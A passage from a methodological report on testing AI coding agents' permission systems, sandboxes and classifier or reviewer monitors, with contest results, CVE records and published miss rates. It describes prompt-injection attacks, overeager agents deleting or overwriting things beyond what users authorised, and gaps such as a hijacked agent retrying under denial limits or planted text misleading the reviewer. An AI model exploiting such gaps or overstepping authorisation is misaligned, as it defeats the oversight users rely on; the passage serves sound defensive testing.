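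The entries also weren't a representative sample of attacks. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that a record number of submissions forced the organisers to be selective, and that more contestants than expected withdrew. Prize money isn't a reliable measure of severity either. *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) explains that later rounds pay less, so an unlucky draw can reduce the reward for equally good research.

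The contest is more useful as evidence of where these products fail. Trend Micro found that the flaws in all three coding agents had similar causes. The agents rely on older developer tools with powerful features that become dangerous when an agent uses them, and they ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge.

Advisories published in September support the first point. The Zero Day Initiative's advisory for the first winning Codex entry describes CVE-2026-19591, a flaw in how Codex handled Git command arguments. The attack required the user to open a malicious folder. The other two wins involved configuration settings, and their CVE numbers are among the three that OpenAI issued for GitSpawn. Contestants and Manifold had independently found some of the same flaws.

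The Zero Day Initiative kept the category for Pwn2Own Ireland 2026, again excluding jailbreaks and permission-less modes.

### Why CVE counts do not rank products

CVE counts can be misleading, as GitSpawn shows. OpenAI issued three CVEs for it, while paddo lists none for Claude Code or Cursor, so a ranking by CVE count would put Codex last. Yet on 1 September, Codex had a fix for the reported flaws, while Claude Code still had an unpatched attack route.

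Part of the difference comes from disclosure policy. OpenAI assigned a separate CVE to each of three Git settings, where another vendor might have used one CVE for all of them or none. None of the three appeared in the Codex repository's security advisories, so even for one product, the total depends on where someone looks. Anthropic closed both of Manifold's reports as duplicates, and paddo found no mention of Git in the changelog entries for the June patch or any later version. Hermes received a CVE although its developers had not responded to six attempts to contact them.

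The count also depends on when it is made. According to the Zero Day Initiative's advisories on CVE-2026-19590 and CVE-2026-19593, OpenAI received the reports on 2 June, but the advisories came out on 10 September. A count made in July would have missed both flaws, and one made in October would have included them twice if it added the contest wins to the GitSpawn CVEs.

Products also differ in how much scrutiny they get. Pwn2Own offered $40,000 for a successful attack on Claude Code or Codex, $30,000 for Cursor and nothing for OpenClaw. But OpenClaw's code is public, which makes it easier for outsiders to study. A product may have few CVEs because it has few flaws or because few people have looked for them.

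Vendors also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers don't count prompt injection alone as a vulnerability, and its default settings don't include a sandbox. The same outcome may therefore be a vulnerability in Codex but documented behaviour in OpenClaw. According to paddo, Anthropic told the security researcher Johann Rehberger that Claude Code's auto mode was a convenience feature rather than a security boundary. xAI, which makes Grok Build, had earlier classed a report of the GitSpawn flaw as only "informative".

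A single design decision can produce CVEs in many products. Tom's Hardware reported that OX Security's research on MCP led to at least ten CVEs rated high or critical, including some in LiteLLM and Windsurf. OX had asked Anthropic for a change to the protocol that would have protected the products built on it. The number of CVEs for such a problem depends on whether developers fix it in the protocol or in each product.

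CVE records are still useful for identifying versions to avoid and for showing testers which assumptions to check in similar products. GitSpawn, for example, was an old editor flaw that reappeared in at least seven agents.

### Recording the exact version

A study of these products should publish the full version number of everything it tested. In one example, researchers examined whether attackers could turn Claude Code and Codex against people using them for defensive security work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* lists the tested versions as Codex 0.142.4 and Claude Code 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199, all on Linux.

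Because the study gives version numbers rather than just "Claude Code and Codex, 2026", readers can check which of the fixes above each version had. Claude Code 2.1.116 lacked both the Plugin4Shell fix and the June patch for GitSpawn, while the three later versions had both. The Codex version had the GitSpawn fix but not the one for Plugin4Shell.

Automatic updates can change the product in the middle of a study, so that the first and last runs test different software. For example, GitLab notes that Claude Code users with standard automatic updates had already received the fix for CVE-2026-24053 when the advisory appeared. Testers should turn off automatic updates, install a chosen version and record the version number that the program reports before and after each batch of runs.

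Without that record, a tester could credit the model with resisting an attack that a patch had blocked. Trend Micro notes that a contestant may spend weeks on an attack against a frequently updated product, then find that it no longer works on the latest version. A published attack could fail for the same reason when a second laboratory tries to repeat it.

GitSpawn returned to Claude Code after Anthropic had fixed it, so a version number later than the fix doesn't prove that a flaw is absent. Running a harmless check like paddo's on the exact version under test gives stronger evidence. The check needs a control that shows it can detect the flaw, because a broken script would make every product look safe.

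The main program's version number doesn't cover every component. The Claude Code GitHub Action has separate versions, plugins have their own hashes, and the behaviour of Git or the shell may depend on which version is installed. Features that run on a vendor's servers, such as cloud review, may change without any update on the user's computer, so the record should also include the date of each run. Old versions keep their known flaws, so testers should run them only in a disposable environment without real credentials.

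## Recording what Claude Code enforces in each permission mode

The version number of Claude Code identifies its known flaws, but two copies of the same version can offer very different protection depending on their settings. A study therefore has to record which permission mode the user chose, since the mode determines which actions run immediately and who reviews the rest. It also has to record any rules the user added for particular tools and whether the sandbox for shell commands was on.

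### The six modes

Anthropic documents six permission modes. None of them includes any limit enforced by the operating system, because the sandbox is a separate setting.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads in the working folder and read-only commands | The user decides |
| acceptEdits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user decides |
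| plan | Reads, plus exploratory commands that a second model approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| auto | Reads, and file edits in the working folder | A second model, the classifier, decides |
| dontAsk | Reads, and actions the user approved in advance | The harness refuses them |
| bypassPermissions | Almost everything | A few exceptions still lead to a prompt or a refusal |

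When a paper reports using "default mode", the term could refer to Manual mode, which is named `default` in settings files, or to auto mode, in which most interactive sessions now start.

Permission rules adjust these modes. A deny rule blocks matching actions in every mode, an ask rule forces a prompt, and an allow rule lets matching actions run without one. The harness matches the rules against the tool call as written, so enforcement doesn't depend on a model's judgment. But a rule against one command doesn't stop a different command with the same effect.

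Claude Code also protects certain files, including Git's settings, shell startup files and most of its own configuration. In manual mode it asks the user before writing to them, in auto mode it sends the write to the classifier, and in bypassPermissions mode it allows the write. Notes in the agent's memory folder are normally exempt, so a tester shouldn't count this protection as a defence against planted memories.

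In bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code still applies deny and ask rules and checks for commands that would delete the home folder or another critical location. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands and that the mode offers "no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions". Anthropic recommends the mode only in isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines.

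### The optional sandbox

The operating system limits Claude Code's shell commands only if the user turns on the sandbox, which is off by default. A sandboxed command can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. It can't contact a new network host without approval.

The sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's file and web tools, local MCP servers or hooks. For example, a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading a folder doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from reading it. To put everything behind one boundary, the user has to run Claude Code itself in a container or virtual machine.

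Two default behaviours weaken the sandbox. If it can't start, perhaps because a software package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. And if a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode the user decides whether to allow this, and in auto mode the classifier does. In bypassPermissions the command runs again outside the sandbox without review, so a laboratory that combines that mode with the default sandbox hasn't confined the agent. One setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and another, strict sandbox mode, turns off the retry.

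Turning on the sandbox can also reduce review of commands. By default, sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even in Manual mode. In auto mode they may also skip the classifier, unless they request network access or Anthropic's servers review them.

### When auto mode became the default

Anthropic changed the starting mode in stages during 2026.

| Date or version | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode launches as a research preview on the Team plan |
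| 10 July | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in it |
| Week of 26 October | Planned extension to most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Version 2.1.283 | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in it on every plan |

The first two dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and the August and October dates from its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The latter supports the change with several safety tests, including a study of 1,053 paid testers and an injection evaluation by Trajectory Labs.

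The change reached the Enterprise plan later. In September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise customers, API keys and cloud providers. The October announcement said Enterprise administrators would get an email before any change. Anthropic's current documentation includes Enterprise in the change that came with version 2.1.283. Administrators can still set another starting mode or remove auto mode, so knowing the plan and version isn't enough to tell which mode an Enterprise session used.

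From version 2.1.302, non-interactive runs, which are convenient for automated tests, start in Manual mode unless the tester chooses another. Because nobody is present, Claude Code refuses every call that needs approval. A laboratory that scripts Claude Code without setting a mode will therefore measure Manual mode with every approval request refused, while most interactive users are in auto mode.

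A session may not start in the permission mode the tester explicitly chose. If auto mode is unavailable, for instance because the model doesn't support it, the session starts in Manual. Testers should record the mode that Claude Code shows once the session is running.

### How auto mode handles an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design at launch. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager actions and honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared resource the agent mistook for a test copy. The classifier also reviews actions that result from an injection.

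When an agent in auto mode opens the credential-stealing file from the earlier repository example, a probe on Anthropic's servers scans the text before it reaches the model. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning to the model's context but leaves the text in place, so the model may still follow the instructions in it.

If the model then requests an action, the harness first applies the user's permission rules. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. If no rule settles the matter, the action falls into one of three tiers:

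- **Tier 1, tools that can't change anything.** File reads and searches run without review.
- **Tier 2, edits in the project folder.** These also run without review, except for edits to protected files. Anthropic reasons that the user can check them later through version control.
- **Tier 3, everything else.** Shell commands, web requests, outside tools, new subagents and writes outside the project go to the classifier.

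The agent may therefore be able to read the credentials without the classifier's approval. In current versions, Claude Code prompts the user the first time the agent uses a file tool outside the working folder, but only in interactive sessions. The classifier's first chance to stop the theft may come when the agent tries to send the data.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it examines the same input again, reasoning step by step, and the second answer determines whether the action runs.

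### What the classifier receives

At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and removed tool results because hostile text arrives through them. In the example, the classifier doesn't receive the planted instructions, but it can detect that the user didn't ask the agent to send credentials to an unknown server.

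Without tool results, the classifier also lacks useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job by its ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation after testing alternatives. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Withholding the user's messages as well reduced misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

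Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts in other ways. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the repository itself and gives the classifier the result.

The classifier now receives CLAUDE.md too, so an attack planted there can reach both the classifier and the agent. Such an attack tests the resistance of both.

Users can also restrict the agent in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block any attempt to push code. But the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, which doesn't affect deny rules.

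### Subagents and repeated blocks

An agent can delegate part of its task to a subagent, which works in its own context. There, the main agent's instructions look like a user's request, so even an unauthorised task would seem approved. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, applies the usual rules to the subagent's actions, and checks the subagent's work and report at the end. If it finds a problem at the end, it only adds a warning to the report, because the subagent has already acted.

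When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can't change these limits.

A non-interactive run usually has nobody to ask for approval. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. A hijacked agent can therefore keep trying, so a study of unattended runs should report how many actions Claude Code blocked in each run.

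### Recording which reviewer ran

Two sessions in auto mode may use different reviewers. Anthropic's servers now review actions in many sessions. When they can't, Claude Code itself usually sends the request to a classifier model. The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, though it was Sonnet 4.6 at launch. Since version 2.1.302, users have been able to choose a different model.

If the server should review an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code does not run the action. This could look like a successful defence, so testers should count missing verdicts separately from real blocks.

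On 6 November, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that, in many sessions with telemetry turned off, it asks the user or refuses the call when the server can't check it, instead of using its own classifier. A laboratory that turns off telemetry to keep its tests private may therefore change the defence it is testing. Claude Code's status screen shows whether server review is on, and its debug log names the classifier model.

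### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

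The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to about nine misses. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, uses this formula:

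(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, or about 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 synthetic leaks, the same calculation gives a narrower range of 4.4% to 7.3%.

These ranges cover only chance variation. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss those more often. The calculation above also assumes one verdict per case, but 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

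Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

### The Apollo Research exercise

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in the UK, later spent two weeks attacking the classifier. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public.

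Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen are the better guide to future performance. If the old version had missed 12% of them, the changes above would leave a miss rate of about 7.8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to come only from the shared examples. Anthropic didn't say whether false alarms increased, and it didn't publish the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. It also cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier.

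### An outside test with 128 ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher miss rate in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests, none involving an attacker, to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the target, how many items they might cover and how serious a mistake would be. A fixed policy defined which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

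Each request ran once in auto mode in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A language model checked each action against the policy, and a human reviewer reached the same conclusion on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81.0%, 95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

| Actions counted | Unsafe | Allowed | Miss rate |
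|---|---|---|---|
| All actions in the outside test | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |
| Only those the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Only file edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Anthropic's overeager actions | 52 | About 9 | 17% |

The 81% measures the whole permission system, including file edits that never reached the classifier. These edits mattered because the test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it sometimes edited the records directly. Such an edit would be a realistic danger in a project whose files control live systems, but might have no effect elsewhere.

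Without those edits, the miss rate is still 70.3%, so they explain only a small part of the gap. The rest probably comes from how the cases were chosen. Anthropic collected actions that people had already recognised as going too far. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, so that a forbidden job might differ from a permitted one only in its owner or ticket number. They warn against comparing their rate directly with Anthropic's 17%, and neither figure measures how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

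The classifier was also less accurate on harmless actions, blocking 22 of the 69 it reviewed (31.9%). The agent completed the task safely for 32.8% of requests in auto mode and 29.7% in bypassPermissions, so auto mode raised the rate only slightly on this set.

### Whether more information would help

Missing tool results may not explain these errors, even though the classifier can't see who owns a job without them. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested permission checkers from several products and found that giving them tool outputs or current details of the target didn't reduce the overall miss rate, which stayed near 60%. The effect varied by model. With both kinds of information, misses fell from 80% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 5 but rose for one of OpenAI's models.

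Explicitly stating what the user had authorised helped far more, reducing Claude Code's miss rate from 67% to 8% and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. The miss rates are based on only 24 unauthorised actions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 67% figure is roughly 47% to 82%.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. When the researchers sent Claude Code's recorded requests to Claude Opus 5.5, only one of the 24 unauthorised actions got through. But Opus refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

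A command that the user clearly requested can still do damage that its text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's alternative system first ran each command in a sandbox, then decided whether to allow it based on what changed. It blocked both commands, and the agent then completed each task safely another way.

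## Recording what Codex enforces in each sandbox and approval setting

In Claude Code, the permission mode mainly determines who reviews an action, and the sandbox is optional. In Codex, the sandbox is the primary control. Its mode determines what a command can do, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask before going further. A study has to record both settings because users can change them independently.

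### What each sandbox mode allows

Codex has three sandbox modes. In `read-only`, commands can read files but not change them. In `workspace-write`, the usual mode for development, they can also write to the project folder and temporary folders. Both modes block network access by default. The third mode, `danger-full-access`, removes all these limits.

The operating system applies the limits to each command and to every process that the command starts, so a script can't escape them by launching another program. Codex uses different mechanisms on macOS, Linux and Windows, and a flaw in one may not exist in the others. The record should therefore include the operating system.

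The default mode restricts writing far more than reading. OpenAI states that Codex can read files "almost anywhere" on the machine. In the earlier example of a repository with planted instructions, the agent could therefore open the developer's credentials without approval. The network block would stop it from sending them, but a tester who turns on network access removes that protection.

Codex keeps the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only. This makes it harder for a sandboxed command to change a settings file that another program later applies outside the sandbox. AGENTS.md is not on OpenAI's list of protected paths, so a hijacked agent may still be able to leave instructions there for later sessions.

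### What the approval policy adds

Under the default policy, `on-request`, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask and does what it can within the limits. A `granular` policy lets the user keep some kinds of approval prompt and reject the rest automatically.

| Setting | Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Network for commands | What happens at the boundary |
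|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only browsing | `read-only` | `on-request` | Off | The user decides |
| Read-only, unattended | `read-only` | `never` | Off | Codex can't cross it |
| Ask for approval | `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Off | The user decides |
| Unattended editing | `workspace-write` | `never` | Off | Codex can't cross it |
| Auto-review | `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Off | A second agent decides |
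| Full Access | `danger-full-access` | `never` | On | There is no boundary |

If a paper reports only "approvals off", the configuration could be one of the strictest or the most permissive. Under `workspace-write`, the `never` policy is stricter than `on-request` because nobody can approve running a command outside the sandbox, but under `danger-full-access` it removes the last check.

Users can also write rules that let particular commands run outside the sandbox without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file allowed a command that starts a new Codex session with no sandbox or approvals. Such rules remove much of the sandbox's protection without changing the mode's name, so a tester should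 save the rules file with the results.

Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool from an app or MCP server if the tool's own label marks the call as destructive. A tool with a missing or wrong label may therefore run without approval. The Codex sandbox doesn't automatically cover MCP servers, but *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of running one inside it.

### Network settings

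Codex has two network settings with similar names. `network_access` determines whether commands can use the network in `workspace-write` mode, and `network_proxy` limits where they can connect once they have access. The proxy has no effect unless network access is also on. If network access is on without the proxy, commands can contact any outside server.

With both on, Codex allows only the domains on the user's list, and an empty list allows none. It also blocks local and private addresses by default. OpenAI warns that its address checks reduce but don't eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding, in which a domain passes the check and then points to a private address. A study that reports network access as on should therefore also publish the domain list.

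### Cloud, desktop and command-line use

The setup phase in OpenAI's isolated cloud containers has network access and can use stored secrets to install software. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access. An attacker who could steal a developer's credentials from a laptop may therefore find none in the cloud container.

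OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, lists the desktop names for these settings as "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" (Auto-review) and "Full access". In the ChatGPT desktop app, the user has to enable the last two in the settings before they appear in the menu. Enabling a mode doesn't select it or change existing chats, so a tester should check the mode shown in the chat.

Command-line users can choose a mode from a menu, in a configuration file or with an option at launch. When Codex opens a folder, it recommends `workspace-write` if the folder is under version control and `read-only` if it isn't. It may also stay in `read-only` until the user trusts the folder. Codex can therefore start in different modes on two machines with the same settings.

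Codex also has a command that runs any program under its sandbox without involving the model. Before a study begins, a tester can use it to check that a harmless write outside the project fails. If the write succeeds, the sandbox isn't working as expected, even if the model behaves well in later tests.

### Changes since spring 2026

The documentation from spring 2026 no longer describes the current product.

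| Version | Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.147.0 | 7 August | New launch option for Auto-review; Codex stops using credentials in untrusted repositories |
| 0.149.0 | 20 August | OpenAI retires the `untrusted` approval policy |
| 0.150.0 | August | Linux and Windows sandboxes block paths they can't evaluate |
| 0.169.0 | 13 November | Non-interactive runs ignore project settings and MCP servers in untrusted folders |
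| 0.170.0 | 18 November | Fixes for permission updates and child threads that lost sandbox restrictions |

The first row comes from *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) and the next two from *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), both on an independent blog about Codex. The November entries come from Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

The `untrusted` policy required approval for any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI replaced it with `on-request`, which requires approval only when Codex needs to act outside the sandbox. A study that used `untrusted` therefore tested Codex with more human review than current users get, unless those users add rules that require approval for particular commands.

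The changes in 0.150.0 and 0.170.0 affect the sandbox itself. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, before 0.150.0 Codex on Linux or Windows could allow access to a path when it failed to determine whether the path was permitted. Before the fix in 0.170.0, Codex may also have dropped a restriction after the user changed permissions or when one conversation started another. Tests of either situation need to be repeated on 0.170.0.

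The old launch option `--full-auto` also causes confusion. OpenAI defined it as `workspace-write` with `on-request` approvals, while *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* describes it as `workspace-write` with no approval prompts. The sandbox was on under both definitions, despite the option's name. The blog's two posts also differ on whether the option ended with 0.147.0 or with a preview of 0.152.0. Readers of a study that reports "full-auto" should check which Codex version it used and, if available, its logs.

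OpenAI is also moving from sandbox modes to permission profiles, which combine file and network rules under one name. A profile can stop commands from reading a folder of keys or any file of stored passwords, which the default `workspace-write` mode doesn't do. But OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that profiles don't combine with the older settings. If `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally uses it and ignores the default profile. A tester who writes a strict profile but leaves `sandbox_mode` in another file could therefore test the old sandbox without realising it.

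### How Auto-review decides

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a separate Codex agent answer approval requests instead of the user and leaves the sandbox unchanged. The agent answers requests to run a command outside the sandbox, contact a blocked server, edit a file elsewhere on the machine or visit a new website in the browser. Requests to control a desktop app through computer use still go to the user.

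Auto-review works only if the approval policy produces requests. If a tester selects Auto-review but sets the policy to `never`, Codex makes no approval requests, so Auto-review has nothing to review.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the proposed action and a shortened transcript. The transcript includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks, though it rarely does.

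Unlike Codex's auto-review, Claude Code's auto mode withholds tool results and the agent's explanations from its classifier. Auto-review has more evidence about what an action will affect, but text planted in a tool result can also reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

The reviewer weighs the risk of the action against what the user authorised. It can approve low- and medium-risk actions, denies critical ones, and approves high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run. As with Claude Code, testers should count these failures separately from real denials.

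When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to reach the same result another way. The agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A hijacked agent may therefore get fewer attempts in one Codex turn than in an unattended Claude Code run, which continues after repeated blocks.

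A persistent agent can continue despite the limit if it is denied in fewer than one in five reviews and never three times in a row, because any result other than a denial resets the count of consecutive denials.

A user can also approve a denied action for one retry, but Auto-review checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

### OpenAI's 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

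| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate for reviewed actions | 713 / 720 | 99.0% |
| Share of all actions not denied | 9,993 / 10,000 | 99.93% |
| Interruptions with manual approval | 720 / 10,000 | 1 in 14 actions |
| Interruptions with Auto-review | 3 / 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 actions |
| Reduction in interruptions | 720 / 3 | 240-fold |

OpenAI rounds the last result to "roughly 200x". The exact ratio is based on only three interruptions, and a fourth would have reduced it to 180. It also depends on the sandbox, because agents with narrower limits will send more requests to the reviewer.

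These counts measure convenience. They don't show how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous, so nobody can calculate a false-negative rate from them. They also don't show whether any of the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox caused damage.

In a separate sample from March 2026, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false-positive rate on those requests was 0.9%. But OpenAI built Auto-review partly because people approve requests they don't fully understand, so some of Auto-review's denials may have been correct.

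### Recall on synthetic cases

OpenAI tested safety mainly on synthetic cases because dangerous actions are rare in its real traffic. It reports recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denied. The remaining share is the false-negative rate.

| Test | Recall | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three attack categories | 99.3% | 0.7% |
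| Prompt injection, all attack categories | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench, hard set | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The 99.3% figure covers attacks that run the attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The 90.2% figure, which appears only in a footnote, adds categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering. Including them raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. Recall on the added cases must have been below 90.2%, and it was about 81% if they made up half the total.

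OpenAI says that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. That may be reasonable, but the miss rate then depends on where the researchers set the threshold for danger, and a user who loses a day's work to a deletion might set it lower.

In the MonitoringBench result, a run counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in it. This is an easier standard than catching each dangerous action, and an action before the rejected one may already have done the harm.

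OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases in these tests, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. The results describe the launch version of the reviewer, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognising risk and the user's intentions, so a later version may perform differently.

### The settings OpenAI uses itself

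In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) published examples of the settings it applies to its own staff.

| Control | OpenAI's setting |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | `read-only` or `workspace-write`; Full Access not available |
| Approval reviewer | Auto-review |
| Writable folders | The user's whole development folder |
| Network | Listed domains allowed, one text-sharing site blocked, unfamiliar domains need approval |
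| Local addresses | Allowed |
| Web search | OpenAI's stored index only |
| Command rules | Viewing pull requests and inspecting Kubernetes systems allowed outside the sandbox |
| Logs | User prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions |

Administrators can turn a setting into a requirement that users can't override. In OpenAI's examples, the limit on sandbox modes is a requirement, while Auto-review is an ordinary setting.

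This configuration is stricter than the product's defaults in some respects and looser in others. Making the whole development folder writable reduces approval requests, but it lets an agent working on one project change files in another. Allowing local addresses removes a default block. The command rules permit only viewing commands, but an agent can still read planted instructions when it views a pull request containing a stranger's text.

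If similar settings were active when OpenAI collected its 10,000 actions, they would have helped keep the number of requests down to 720. A company that turns on only Auto-review shouldn't expect the same ratio of requests to actions.

### Boundary review and action review

Codex's auto-review examines requests to leave the sandbox, which the operating system enforces. Claude Code's auto mode instead sends most shell commands to a classifier, usually with no sandbox around them, so the two designs leave different actions unexamined.

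| Action | Codex with Auto-review | Claude Code in auto mode, sandbox off |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a private file outside the project with a file tool or command | No review | No classifier review of the file tool; the classifier reviews most commands |
| Editing the project's source code | No review | No review |
| Running a script that deletes project files | No review | The classifier reviews the command |
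| Running a script that secretly contacts an outside server | The sandbox blocks the connection | The classifier reviews the command but may not detect the connection |
| Openly sending data to an unknown server | Auto-review decides | The classifier decides |

Codex is weaker against harm within the project, because its sandbox lets an agent delete a week of uncommitted work without triggering a review. It is stronger than Claude Code against effects that a command's text doesn't reveal. Claude Code's classifier has to predict what a script will do, while the Codex sandbox blocks a script's network connection even if nobody predicted it.

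Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, notes that the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex depend on a model's judgement, while a sandbox doesn't. In Codex, however, a wrong approval opens the sandbox for that action, including any hidden effects of the command. Willison's tools send an agent's commands to a separate Linux system that can access only chosen folders and servers. They work with both products, so a tester could put the same boundary around commands from either one.

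The published error rates are not enough to rank Auto-review and the Claude Code classifier. For overeager actions, Anthropic reports a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases, and OpenAI reports 9.7% on synthetic ones. Even rates measured on identical cases would not be directly comparable, because the two reviewers receive different shares of an agent's actions. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions. If the Claude Code classifier receives all 100 and misses 17%, it misses 17 actions. If Auto-review misses 10% of those it receives, the number it misses depends on how many reach it.

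| Dangerous actions that need to leave the sandbox | Allowed by Codex | Allowed by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 10 | 17 |
| 40 of 100 | 4 after review, plus 60 inside the sandbox | 17 |

In the second case, Codex allows 64 dangerous actions with the same reviewer and miss rate. The sandbox limits the damage from 60 of them, so the count alone doesn't show which outcome is worse either.

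The false-alarm rates also can't be compared directly, because they have different denominators. Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved and 0.07% of all actions in OpenAI's example, so its rate looks worse or better than Anthropic's depending on which figure is used. To compare the products, a tester has to give both of them the same tasks and attacks, then record what each one read, changed or sent, including through actions that no reviewer examined.

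## Recording what OpenClaw and its hardened versions enforce

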